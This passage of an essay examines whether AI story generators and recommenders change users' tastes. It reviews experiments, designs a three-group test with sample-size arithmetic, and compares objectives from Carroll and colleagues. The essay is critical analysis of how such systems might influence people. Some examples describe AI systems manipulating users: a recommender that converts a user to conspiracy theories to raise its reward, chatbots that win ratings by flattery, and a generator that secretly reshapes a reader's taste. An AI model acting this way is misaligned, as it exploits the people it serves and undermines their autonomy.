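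Anderson and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 540,000 users of Spotify's free version. For one week, the service ordered songs in certain playlists by popularity, by similarity to the user's past listening, or by a trained model's predictions. People with narrow listening habits played 26 per cent more songs when the order was based on similarity rather than popularity, and people with broad habits played 10 per cent more. Because users were assigned at random, this is good evidence about which order keeps people listening, but nobody measured what they liked after the experiment ended, so it can't show whether their taste changed.

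### Output, delegated choices and taste

Experiments with generative tools have measured several things that are easy to mistake for a change in taste. A story Ana writes with an assistant may be more ornate because the assistant wrote half the sentences, and an agent that orders novels for her may choose books she would never have picked. We can't tell from either result whether her taste has changed.

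*AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) compared people whose writing assistant drew on passages they had highlighted with people who had an ordinary assistant. The first group made fewer edits, relied more on the AI's text and produced shorter drafts, but the two groups were about equally satisfied. The study did not test what the writers preferred to read or how they wrote afterwards without help, so it doesn't show whether their taste changed.

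Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, studied choices that an agent makes on someone's behalf. In their first study, a language model chose between pairs of Facebook pages that a person already followed, and did this for 1,000 people. When the model had a description of the person, its selections covered a range of topics 0.31 standard deviations narrower than a random selection from the same pairs. It favoured popular pages more strongly when it had no description.

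In the second study, 348 people chose films, books and podcasts from catalogues of 150 items, and agents chose from the same catalogues for them. Agents that knew something about the person picked less popular items than the person did. Their selections covered as many topics as the person's own, but were 0.18 standard deviations more alike on a second measure.

These are differences between an agent's choices and a person's. Nobody had to watch the films, so the studies can't show how using the agent over time would affect a person's taste. Part of the second study did test influence on people, by showing them the catalogue in random order, in an order chosen by a general model, or in one chosen by a model with information about them. The order had almost no effect on how varied or unusual people's own choices were. This is mildly reassuring, but each person made these choices in a single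 session.

Other experiments have tested what people do after losing access to a tool. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who lost an AI assistant after 10 to 15 minutes did worse on arithmetic and reading tasks than people who had never had one, and they gave up more often. Unlike the music studies, this one had a comparison group that never used the tool, but it measured skill and persistence, not taste. In *Stop Writing for Me* (2026), actors who had used an AI tool that questioned them about their characters reported that they still tended to ask themselves similar questions once it was gone (an average answer of 4.87 on a 7-point scale). This result relies on self-reports, and an actor can pick up such a habit without coming to prefer different plays.

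*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a project that is closer to what the operator needs because it is about preferences, though for emotional support from AI. In the project's earlier experiments, people chose a partner for their next conversation immediately after a short interaction. Because that choice might reflect only what had just happened, the researchers worked with OpenAI on a month-long experiment in which people talked to an AI every day and were randomly assigned to personal topics, impersonal topics or open-ended conversation.

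None of these experiments measured whether people's taste in stories, images or music changed after they used a generator, so the results are not evidence that taste stays the same.

### A test with three groups

An operator could test for a change in taste by randomly assigning new readers to three groups. All readers first choose from the same options, so the service can fit a preference vector for each person. For the next six months, one group uses a generator that keeps updating the vector, another uses a frozen generator that keeps the original vector, and the third reads whatever it likes without a generator. The third group shows how taste would have developed anyway. Then nobody uses a generator for a month.

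All three groups rate the same plain and ornate passages before the six months, straight after them, and again after the month's break. Human authors should write these passages, because if readers rated generated stories, the adapting group might give higher ratings because it recognised the generator's habits or because the stories fitted its members better. Every group rates the passages equally often, so any liking that comes from rereading should largely cancel out when the groups are compared.

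The results could support several conclusions:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both generator groups differ from the group without one, but not from each other | Reading the generator's stories changed taste, and updating the vector added little |
| The adapting group differs from the frozen group | Updating the vector changed taste, as a feedback loop would |
| A difference appears after six months but is gone after the break | Satiation or another temporary effect |
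| Individual readers change less with a generator than without one | Entrenchment |

A group average could hide some changes in taste. If the generator makes fans of plain prose even fonder of plain prose and fans of ornate prose even fonder of ornate prose, the two changes would cancel out. The operator can avoid this by counting a shift as positive when it strengthens a reader's initial preference. Regression to the mean also affects this measure, but does so equally in all three groups.

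*Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026), a small pilot study, found that results in its no-AI group varied considerably with how much people normally used AI. The operator could therefore group people by their usual level of use, as the paper suggests, then assign them at random within each level. He could also ask during the test whether anyone has been using another generator. He might add a group that receives human-written stories every evening, since a nightly story could make people read more, and that alone could create a difference between the generator groups and the rest.

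Researchers can keep people away from AI and contact them later. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), some participants stopped using AI for a time, and researchers surveyed 442 people two weeks after the restriction ended. Those who had stopped still used AI less and felt less lonely than the comparison group.

The operator should also invite everyone back for the final ratings, including those who gave up on the stories. Dropouts can unbalance even carefully assigned groups. In Porcaro and colleagues' study, more people assigned to the varied group never started, which left the groups unequal on the sorting task before anyone had heard a mix.

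### How many readers the test needs

The number of readers depends on the smallest effect the operator wants to detect. Let d be the difference between two groups' average shifts, divided by the standard deviation of individual readers' shifts. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level:

readers per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 is the same threshold as in the test of Ana's ratings, and the 0.84 is the extra margin that puts the result above the threshold four times out of five. The factor of 2 is there because both groups' averages contain chance error.

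| Difference to detect (d) | Readers per group | Readers in three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 189 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 1,176 |
| 0.1 | 1,568 | 4,704 |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of readers needed. If readers' measured shifts have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, as in the earlier illustration, a d of 0.2 is an average shift of 0.14 points. A shift that small could not be detected in Ana alone, because hers had to exceed 1.24 points. But it could matter across a large service, especially if it continued year after year.

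Rearranged, the formula gives the smallest difference a study can reliably detect, which is about 0.53 for two groups of 55. Porcaro and colleagues planned for at least 50 people per group to detect a medium effect, usually taken as 0.5, and accepted a 10 per cent risk of a false positive. With the 45 and 49 people they analysed, a true difference of 0.2 would reach significance at the 5 per cent level only about one time in six. Their failure to find a difference in openness is therefore weak evidence that variety doesn't matter.

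The operator also has to allow for dropouts. If the test lost readers at the same rate as that study, in which 94 of 110 people remained for the analysis, he would have to recruit about 460 per group, or 1,380 altogether. Making three comparisons between groups also raises the risk of a false positive. To keep the overall risk at 5 per cent, he could raise the significance threshold from 1.96 to 2.39, which would increase the requirement to about 520 readers per group before allowing for dropouts.

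Collecting more ratings from each reader would reduce the number of readers needed. If each reader rates every passage four separate times per occasion, the noise variance falls from 0.40 to 0.10, and the total variance of a measured shift falls from 0.49 to 0.19. Detecting the same average shift of 0.14 points then takes about 150 readers per group instead of 392. With ten plain and ten ornate passages, each reader would have to give 240 ratings over the three occasions.

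Extra ratings help even more when the operator is testing for entrenchment, because the operator then compares how much readers' shifts vary with and without the generator. Suppose the generator stops all real change. With one rating per passage, the variance of measured shifts would be 0.49 without the generator and 0.40 with it. With n readers in each group, the logarithm of the ratio of the two variances has a standard error of about 2/√n, so detecting this difference takes about 760 readers per group. With four ratings per passage, the variances would be 0.19 and 0.10, and the test would need only about 76 readers per group. If the generator only halved the usual size of the changes, the test would need about 160 readers per group, still with four ratings per passage.

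## Deciding which version of a person's taste to serve

A test with three groups can show that a generator changed its readers' taste, but the operator must still decide whether the change is good. Suppose Ana enjoys plain prose now and would enjoy ornate prose even more once she got used to it. The operator can't use her satisfaction to decide whether to get her used to it, because the answer depends on whether he measures satisfaction by her current taste or by the one she would acquire.

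### Thirty stories and two tastes

As an illustration, suppose Ana's present taste gives a plain story 5 points and an ornate one 1. After ten ornate stories her taste changes, and from then on she gives ornate stories 8 points and plain ones 4. Having no generator is worth 3 points a story on either taste. The operator has thirty stories to serve and compares two plans:

| Taste used to judge the stories | Thirty ornate stories | Thirty plain stories |
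|---|---|---|
| Her taste as she reads each one | 10 × 1 + 20 × 8 = 170 | 30 × 5 = 150 |
| Her first taste | 30 × 1 = 30 | 30 × 5 = 150 |
| Her last taste | 30 × 8 = 240 | 30 × 5 = 150 |

In the bottom row, the plain plan scores 150 because a reader who gets only plain stories ends with the taste she started with.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single plan is best according to every taste the person could come to have. Their model can score the same action differently for each state of mind, so the system's designer has to choose which scores to add up.

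They think satiation should generally not count as a change of this kind. If Ana has merely read too many plain stories, the operator doesn't need to choose between two tastes.

### Objectives that reward unwanted influence

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, or ways of choosing the scores, and find that each one can either reward influence the person may not want or forbid too much. The rows of the table correspond to the three objectives they call real-time, initial and final reward.

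Real-time reward is appealing because it scores each story by Ana's taste when she reads it. Recommenders that learn to maximise clicks over a long period use roughly this reward. However, such a system can increase its reward by making people easier to please. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one 100. If the system plans more than two steps ahead, it always earns the most reward by converting him.

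For Ana, the first ten ornate stories score 40 points less in total than ten plain ones would, and each later one scores 3 more than a plain one. The ornate plan overtakes the plain one at the 24th story, 122 points to 120. A system would therefore change her taste if it planned 24 stories ahead, but not if it planned 23.

Final reward is based on the idea that people often judge better in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues compare it to the usual way of training chatbots, in which people rate a reply after reading it, so a chatbot can raise its ratings by flattering or persuading them. Final reward doesn't count what the person felt along the way. If the operator served Ana twenty plain stories and then ten ornate ones, she would get only 110 points of enjoyment as she read. But the same thirty stories score 160 when judged by her final taste, so this plan scores higher under final reward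 than thirty plain stories, which she would have enjoyed more as she read.

Initial reward seems safer because a system can't raise its score by changing the taste it is scored against. But the system can still change a person to achieve what he first wanted. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet, although he wouldn't be happy as one. An assistant that serves this initial ambition pushes him to become a poet and keeps him one even when he dislikes the life.

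A designer can also pick one taste as the correct one, which Carroll and colleagues call privileged reward. For Ana, this might be the taste she would have if she were calm and well informed. If that were her later taste, thirty ornate stories would beat thirty plain ones by 240 to 120. But nobody can observe what Ana would like in that state, so the operator would be choosing for her. Serving the chosen taste could still lead her away from it, as it did with Derek.

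### Objectives that forbid too much

Initial reward also has the opposite fault. It would keep Ana on plain prose even if her reading group had already taught her to love ornate prose. The natural shifts objective corrects this by judging each story with the taste she would have had by then without the generator. But if Ana would have stayed with plain prose, the ornate plan again scores only 30, so the generator could never help her develop a taste she wouldn't have developed without it. Derek's problem remains too, because he would have had his ambition anyway.

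Another objective, constrained real-time reward, maximises Ana's enjoyment as she reads but allows only plans under which her taste develops exactly as it would have without the operator's influence. In the simple example, she gets thirty plain stories. If every story changed her taste slightly, the operator couldn't serve any. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues tried, doing nothing was the only plan that met this constraint.

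A system with a myopic objective optimises only for the next step. It would give Ana a plain story every evening, because she now rates plain stories 5 and ornate ones 1, so it would never reveal that she could come to rate ornate stories 8. A myopic objective also doesn't rule out harmful influence. Clickbait gets a strong response today but makes people trust the service less later, and the objective doesn't count that loss.

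### Requiring an improvement on every taste

The eighth objective, ParetoUD, allows influence on one condition. Judged by every taste the person could come to have, the plan must be at least as good as having no system. This condition, which the "UD" stands for, is called unambiguous desirability. For thirty stories, of which n are ornate, Ana's two tastes give:

score by her first taste = n + 5 × (30 − n) = 150 − 4n

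score by her later taste = 8n + 4 × (30 − n) = 120 + 4n

Having no generator scores 30 × 3 = 90 by either taste. With n ornate stories, the score by her second taste is always above 90, but the score by her first taste is at least 90 only if n is 15 or less. The operator can therefore serve at most 15 ornate stories without leaving her worse off by either taste than with no generator. Thirty would score only 30 by her first taste.

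The objective then rules out any plan if another acceptable plan scores higher on one taste and no lower on the other. But each additional ornate story lowers a plan's score by 4 points on Ana's first taste and raises it by 4 on her later one, so the operator can't use this rule to eliminate any number from 0 to 15. His choice still affects whether she acquires the new taste, since she never does at 0 but does at 15.

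The scores also don't reflect the order of the stories, which affects how much she enjoys them. With 15 of each kind, she gets 125 points of enjoyment as she reads if the plain stories come first and 110 if the ornate ones do. Both totals are below the 150 she would get from plain stories alone. To beat 150 within thirty stories, the operator would have to serve at least 24 ornate ones, which the rule forbids.

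A longer plan can satisfy both requirements. Over sixty stories, the rule allows thirty ornate ones. If Ana reads thirty plain stories and then thirty ornate ones, she gets 150 + 10 + 160 = 320 points as she reads, compared with 300 for sixty plain stories. The plan works only if she keeps using the service long enough. If she leaves after forty stories, she will have read ten she disliked and gained nothing from her new taste.

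The result also depends on what Ana would read without the generator. Suppose she has a good library nearby, and reading from it is worth 4.5 points a story by either taste, or 135 in all. To pass by her first taste, a plan can now include at most three ornate stories, but to pass by her later taste it needs at least four. No mixture passes both, so the rule would require the operator to shut the generator down for her. Her later taste can block a plan even if she never acquires it, because the rule covers every taste she could reach. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that in many settings doing nothing may be the only plan that passes.

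They also argue that the right objective can't always be identified from the numbers alone. The figures for Ana could describe a literature course that she is glad she took, or a service that wears down her resistance to purple prose because such prose is cheaper to produce. Their model can't directly record whether a person wants to be influenced, which they list as a limitation.

### Working towards a taste one lacks

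Suppose Ana's taste would change in the same way whether a teacher, a friend or a generator introduced her to ornate prose with the same ten stories. All eight objectives would treat the three cases alike, but there are philosophical reasons to treat them differently.

One reason is that Ana may have wanted the change. Wanting it can seem unreasonable, because her present taste gives her little reason to read stories she rates 1, and she doesn't yet have the taste that would give her a better reason. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued that in a choice like this, it would be arbitrary to favour the reasons of either the person someone is now or the person they would become.

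Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, disagrees. She distinguishes aspiration, in which people work towards a value they can't yet fully appreciate, from self-cultivation, in which they change themselves to serve a value they already have. She once gave up vegetarianism to be a good guest to her relatives in Hungary. That was self-cultivation, because she knew from the start what she would gain.

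Callard's example of aspiration is Bill, who has never been a fan of classical music. He takes a class, listens to a piece every night and buys a subscription to the symphony. He wants to appreciate the music for its own sake, and doesn't expect it to relax him or impress anyone. His grasp of what is good about the music improves as he goes. In *Proleptic Reasons* (2016), Callard says such a person knows that their appreciation is defective and needs to improve.

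Callard uses university students to argue that aspiration really happens. She concludes that they must be working towards values they only partly grasp, because two other models of their education don't fit. On the parental model, teachers know what is valuable and students merely undergo the change, which is a fitting way to treat small children but not adults. On the consumer model, students buy something they already know they want, but they came to university partly to learn what to want.

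*Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of her book on the subject, objects that her learners seem to respect their pursuits without desiring them. Perhaps Bill enjoys some of what he hears and wants more. If so, Ana's case is less puzzling, because enjoying a single sentence in an ornate story would be an ordinary reason to try another.

Callard thinks a change is a person's own work if she makes it for reasons she recognises. Ana meets this condition if she takes the teacher's course because she suspects she is missing something in Victorian novels. Callard remembers a teacher who often answered her remarks with just "Another sentence", which made her find more to say without telling her what to think. A friend who lends Ana a novel can help in the same way. The case is less clear if Ana reads the novel only to avoid giving offence and ends up liking it. This is much like Callard's example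 of someone who starts exercising under peer pressure.

A generator that secretly makes Ana's stories a little more ornate each night fails this test, because she can't be changing for her own reasons if she doesn't know her taste is changing. But if she asks the generator to help her learn to enjoy ornate prose, the same ten stories help her make a change she has chosen.

Two of the eight objectives resemble the models that Callard rejects. Judging by Ana's first taste treats her as a consumer who already knows what she wants, and choosing a privileged taste for her is parental. Callard says it would be false and offensive to claim that she knows better than her students what a flourishing life is for them. An operator has even less basis for such a claim about his readers. However, Callard assumes that the changes she discusses are for the better, so we can use her account to judge whether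 a change is Ana's own, but not whether ornate prose is worth the effort.

### Liking what is available

People can also lose their taste for things they can't get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He calls preferences formed this way adaptive preferences. The fox's lack of interest can't justify keeping the grapes from him, since he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them. We miss this if we judge an arrangement only by how well it satisfies people's wants, because withholding grapes he doesn't want then counts as harmless.

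Elster also argues that if preferences adapted without limit, people would be satisfied with whatever we did, so we couldn't use their satisfaction to decide what to do. Suppose that after reading ten stories in any style, Ana would give each story in that style 8 points. Judged by her final taste, thirty stories in one style would always score 240, whether the generator wrote ornate prose, clipped prose or bad imitations of Dickens.

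Elster contrasts the fox with people who deliberately shape their own desires, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might. The fox's desire changes through a cause that works "behind his back".

The three introductions also differ in how much they limit what Ana reads. The teacher's reading list restricts her for a term, but she chose the course and can read what she likes at home. The friend doesn't restrict her at all. The generator is the most worrying if it supplies most of her reading and stops offering plain stories, since she may come to like ornate prose only because it's available.

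The argument also applies to a generator that produces only plain prose. If Ana never gets a good ornate story and tells herself that such writing is pretentious, she is in the fox's position. Her contentment with plain prose would be a poor reason to offer her nothing else.

To check for an adaptive preference, the operator could make plain and ornate stories equally easy to get for a month and see which Ana chooses. This is only a partial test, because a taste that began with a restriction may outlast it. Even an adapted taste deserves some weight, and Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators would dismiss such preferences entirely. If Ana now loves ornate prose, the operator has a reason to serve it, though that doesn't justify having taken the plain stories away.

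An unnoticed cause is not enough to discredit a taste. If it were, few tastes could be trusted. Cutting's students preferred the paintings reproduced most often in books, although they recognised hardly any of them, and a friend's bookshelves could affect Ana in the same way. The generator is different because its operator may know what is changing Ana's taste and can tell her.

### Judging for oneself

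A third reason to treat the cases differently concerns how Ana makes up her mind. In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, Nguyen argues that people should reach judgments about art through their own efforts instead of adopting an expert's. He imagines a museum visitor named Brandon who always follows the audio tour. Brandon looks at every detail it mentions and accepts its verdict only once he can see the point for himself. His opinions may well be correct, but he never chooses what to look at or forms his own interpretation, and Nguyen thinks this makes his engagement with art poorer.

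Nguyen argues that we should treat art differently from science, where we readily rely on experts. In science we mainly want correct conclusions, whereas in art we try to reach them for the sake of the looking, comparing and rethinking this involves, much as people playing a game try to win but play for the sake of playing. On this view, someone who adopts a critic's verdict may reach the correct conclusion but misses the activity that made it worth seeking.

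Nguyen still welcomes advice about where to look. If a friend tells him that he missed the groove in an album he found dull, he has a reason to listen again, but not to adopt the friend's opinion. By this standard, a good teacher would show Ana how a long sentence in a novel follows a character's thoughts, rather than tell her the novel is great and expect her to agree. The generator could likewise point to a passage in a story and let her judge the story herself, or it could attach "you'll love this" and a predicted score.

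The generator also decides which stories Ana can judge. Martínez Marín points out in *Varieties of Aesthetic Autonomy* that autonomy applies to several stages of appreciation. Ana might form her own opinion of every story and still resemble Brandon if she never looks for stories herself. A search box and a selection of stories outside her profile would give her more independence than a better explanation of each recommendation.

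Nguyen's own experience with food also casts doubt on adding up points. He used to enjoy TV dinners and fast food. Then he travelled with a friend who knew more about food, and when he came home to a small town, the burgers and fish sticks no longer appealed to him. He made fewer favourable judgments, but he thinks his aesthetic life improved because he had learned something. Similarly, Ana's score for plain stories falls from 5 to 4 once she learns to enjoy ornate ones. If she left the service and found only plain stories elsewhere, she would enjoy her reading less, but on Nguyen's view she might still be better off.

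This is a reason to offer Ana the chance to learn, but it doesn't entitle the operator to decide that she must. She may just want a pleasant story before she falls asleep. In *Art as a Shelter from Science* (2023), Nguyen argues that we avoid experts' verdicts because of social norms we have adopted, much like the rules of a game. If so, it seems reasonable for Ana to set those norms aside when she is tired and let the generator choose.

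### A trial of user controls

All three positions favour giving Ana more say, but they don't show whether readers would use it. In *Beyond Centralization*, Slokom and Bellogin (2026) tested a film recommender with a catalogue of 8,807 titles on 22 people in six countries. They report that the trial lasted 53 days. Each person's viewing history stayed on their own device, which trained a model locally and shared only the model updates, with noise added to protect privacy.

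Users could switch at any time between ordinary personalised recommendations and a list of 60 per cent varied genres and 40 per cent personalised choices. They could also ask why the system had recommended a film, block it from appearing again, see charts of their activity, or stop sharing updates.

People clicked on 65.37 per cent of the personalised recommendations and 62.07 per cent of those on the varied list. Slokom and Bellogin conclude that users prefer personalisation when they have a choice, but they report no significance test. If the 1,867 recommendations they collected were split evenly between the two lists and each click were independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in seven. Clicks by the same person aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than this estimate suggests.

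The trial also didn't randomly assign people to the two lists. Someone might have switched to the varied recommendations on an evening when nothing appealed to her, which would lower that list's click rate. And a click shows what a person wanted to watch that evening, which may differ from the taste she wants the system to serve over the coming year.

The evidence that people used the controls is somewhat better. They changed their settings 248 times, or about 11 times each, and blocked films at least 79 times. Some of these settings affected only the display or the explanations. Average satisfaction was 3.93 out of 5. Slokom and Bellogin say that control increased trust, but the trial had no comparison group without the controls, so it can't establish this.

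### Viewing, editing and resetting a profile

A story service could let Ana view, edit or reset her profile, and switch it on or off for each story, as Midjourney's users can for each image.

A user who sees "ornateness: −1.0" in her profile may not know what it means. A dated summary would be more useful, such as "you chose the plain story in eight of ten pairs in January and four of ten in December". She could then consider whether she had noticed the change and whether she likes it.

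She can edit her profile to ask for a taste she wants but doesn't yet have. If she raises the weight on ornateness, the system should record this separately from what it has learned from her choices. Otherwise it might treat the edit as her present taste and serve only ornate stories, or treat her first few low ratings as proof that she didn't mean it. The operator could add a setting that makes one story in three ornate until she changes it.

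A reset deletes the record of Ana's choices but doesn't change her taste. If thirty ornate stories have changed her taste, her new choices will reflect that, and the system will soon rebuild much the same profile. A reset therefore works well when the system has misjudged her taste, but does little to undo reshaping. The system also can't serve her as well after a reset until she has made new choices. Saving a copy of the January profile would let her try stories chosen for her earlier taste without starting again.

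Even with these controls, the operator remains responsible, because he chooses the default settings, which features Ana can adjust and what the generator trains on, including the outside stories that help determine where her taste settles. Carroll and colleagues warn that commercial incentives will often conflict with users' well-being. If ornate stories kept people subscribed for longer, the operator would have a motive to make them the default whether or not Ana benefited.

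### When the influence has already happened

If the operator asks Ana whether she wants her taste to change, her answer will depend on when he asks. After reading ten ornate stories, she gives ornate stories 8 points and plain ones 4, so if he then asks whether she would like more ornate stories, she sincerely says yes. She would say so whether she had asked for the change or the generator had made it secretly. A service that changed its readers' taste before asking them would therefore get the most approval from the readers it had influenced most.

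Asking people about their taste again every few months doesn't solve this. Carroll and colleagues point out that once a system has locked in a person's preferences, periodic retraining may not undo this, because the person may ask for more of the same each time. Asking after a month's break wouldn't solve it either, because an acquired taste could survive the break.

Asking Ana in January, before the first ornate story, avoids this problem, but her answer may depend on the question. Given her present taste, she would say no if asked whether she would like thirty ornate stories, but she may well say yes if asked whether she would like to become someone who enjoys them. The operator should ask the second question and tell her that she will probably dislike ten stories and may enjoy plain prose less afterwards. Even then she can't fully know what she is agreeing to, because she hasn't yet had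 the experience that would make ornate prose worth 8 points to her.

Ana's early agreement also shouldn't bind her completely. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Carroll and colleagues leave open which request the assistant should follow. Much less is at stake with prose, so if Ana asks for a plain story halfway through her month of ornate ones, the generator should remind her of her plan and then write the plain story.

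The operator can also ask people the generator hasn't influenced. He could describe the change to new readers whose taste resembles Ana's in January, let them read some of the stories, and ask whether they would want their own taste to change in the same way. They can't consent for her or feel what she now feels about ornate prose. But if most of them would object and only the readers who have already changed approve, he shouldn't rely on that approval to justify changing anyone else.

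Ana's case is clearest if she asked for the change in January and is still glad of it in December, after a break and with plain stories easily available. If she never asked but is glad now, the operator should tell her what happened, serve the prose she now enjoys and stop pushing her taste further. If she asked and now regrets it, he can restore her January profile and offer plain stories again, although he can't promise she will enjoy them as much as before.
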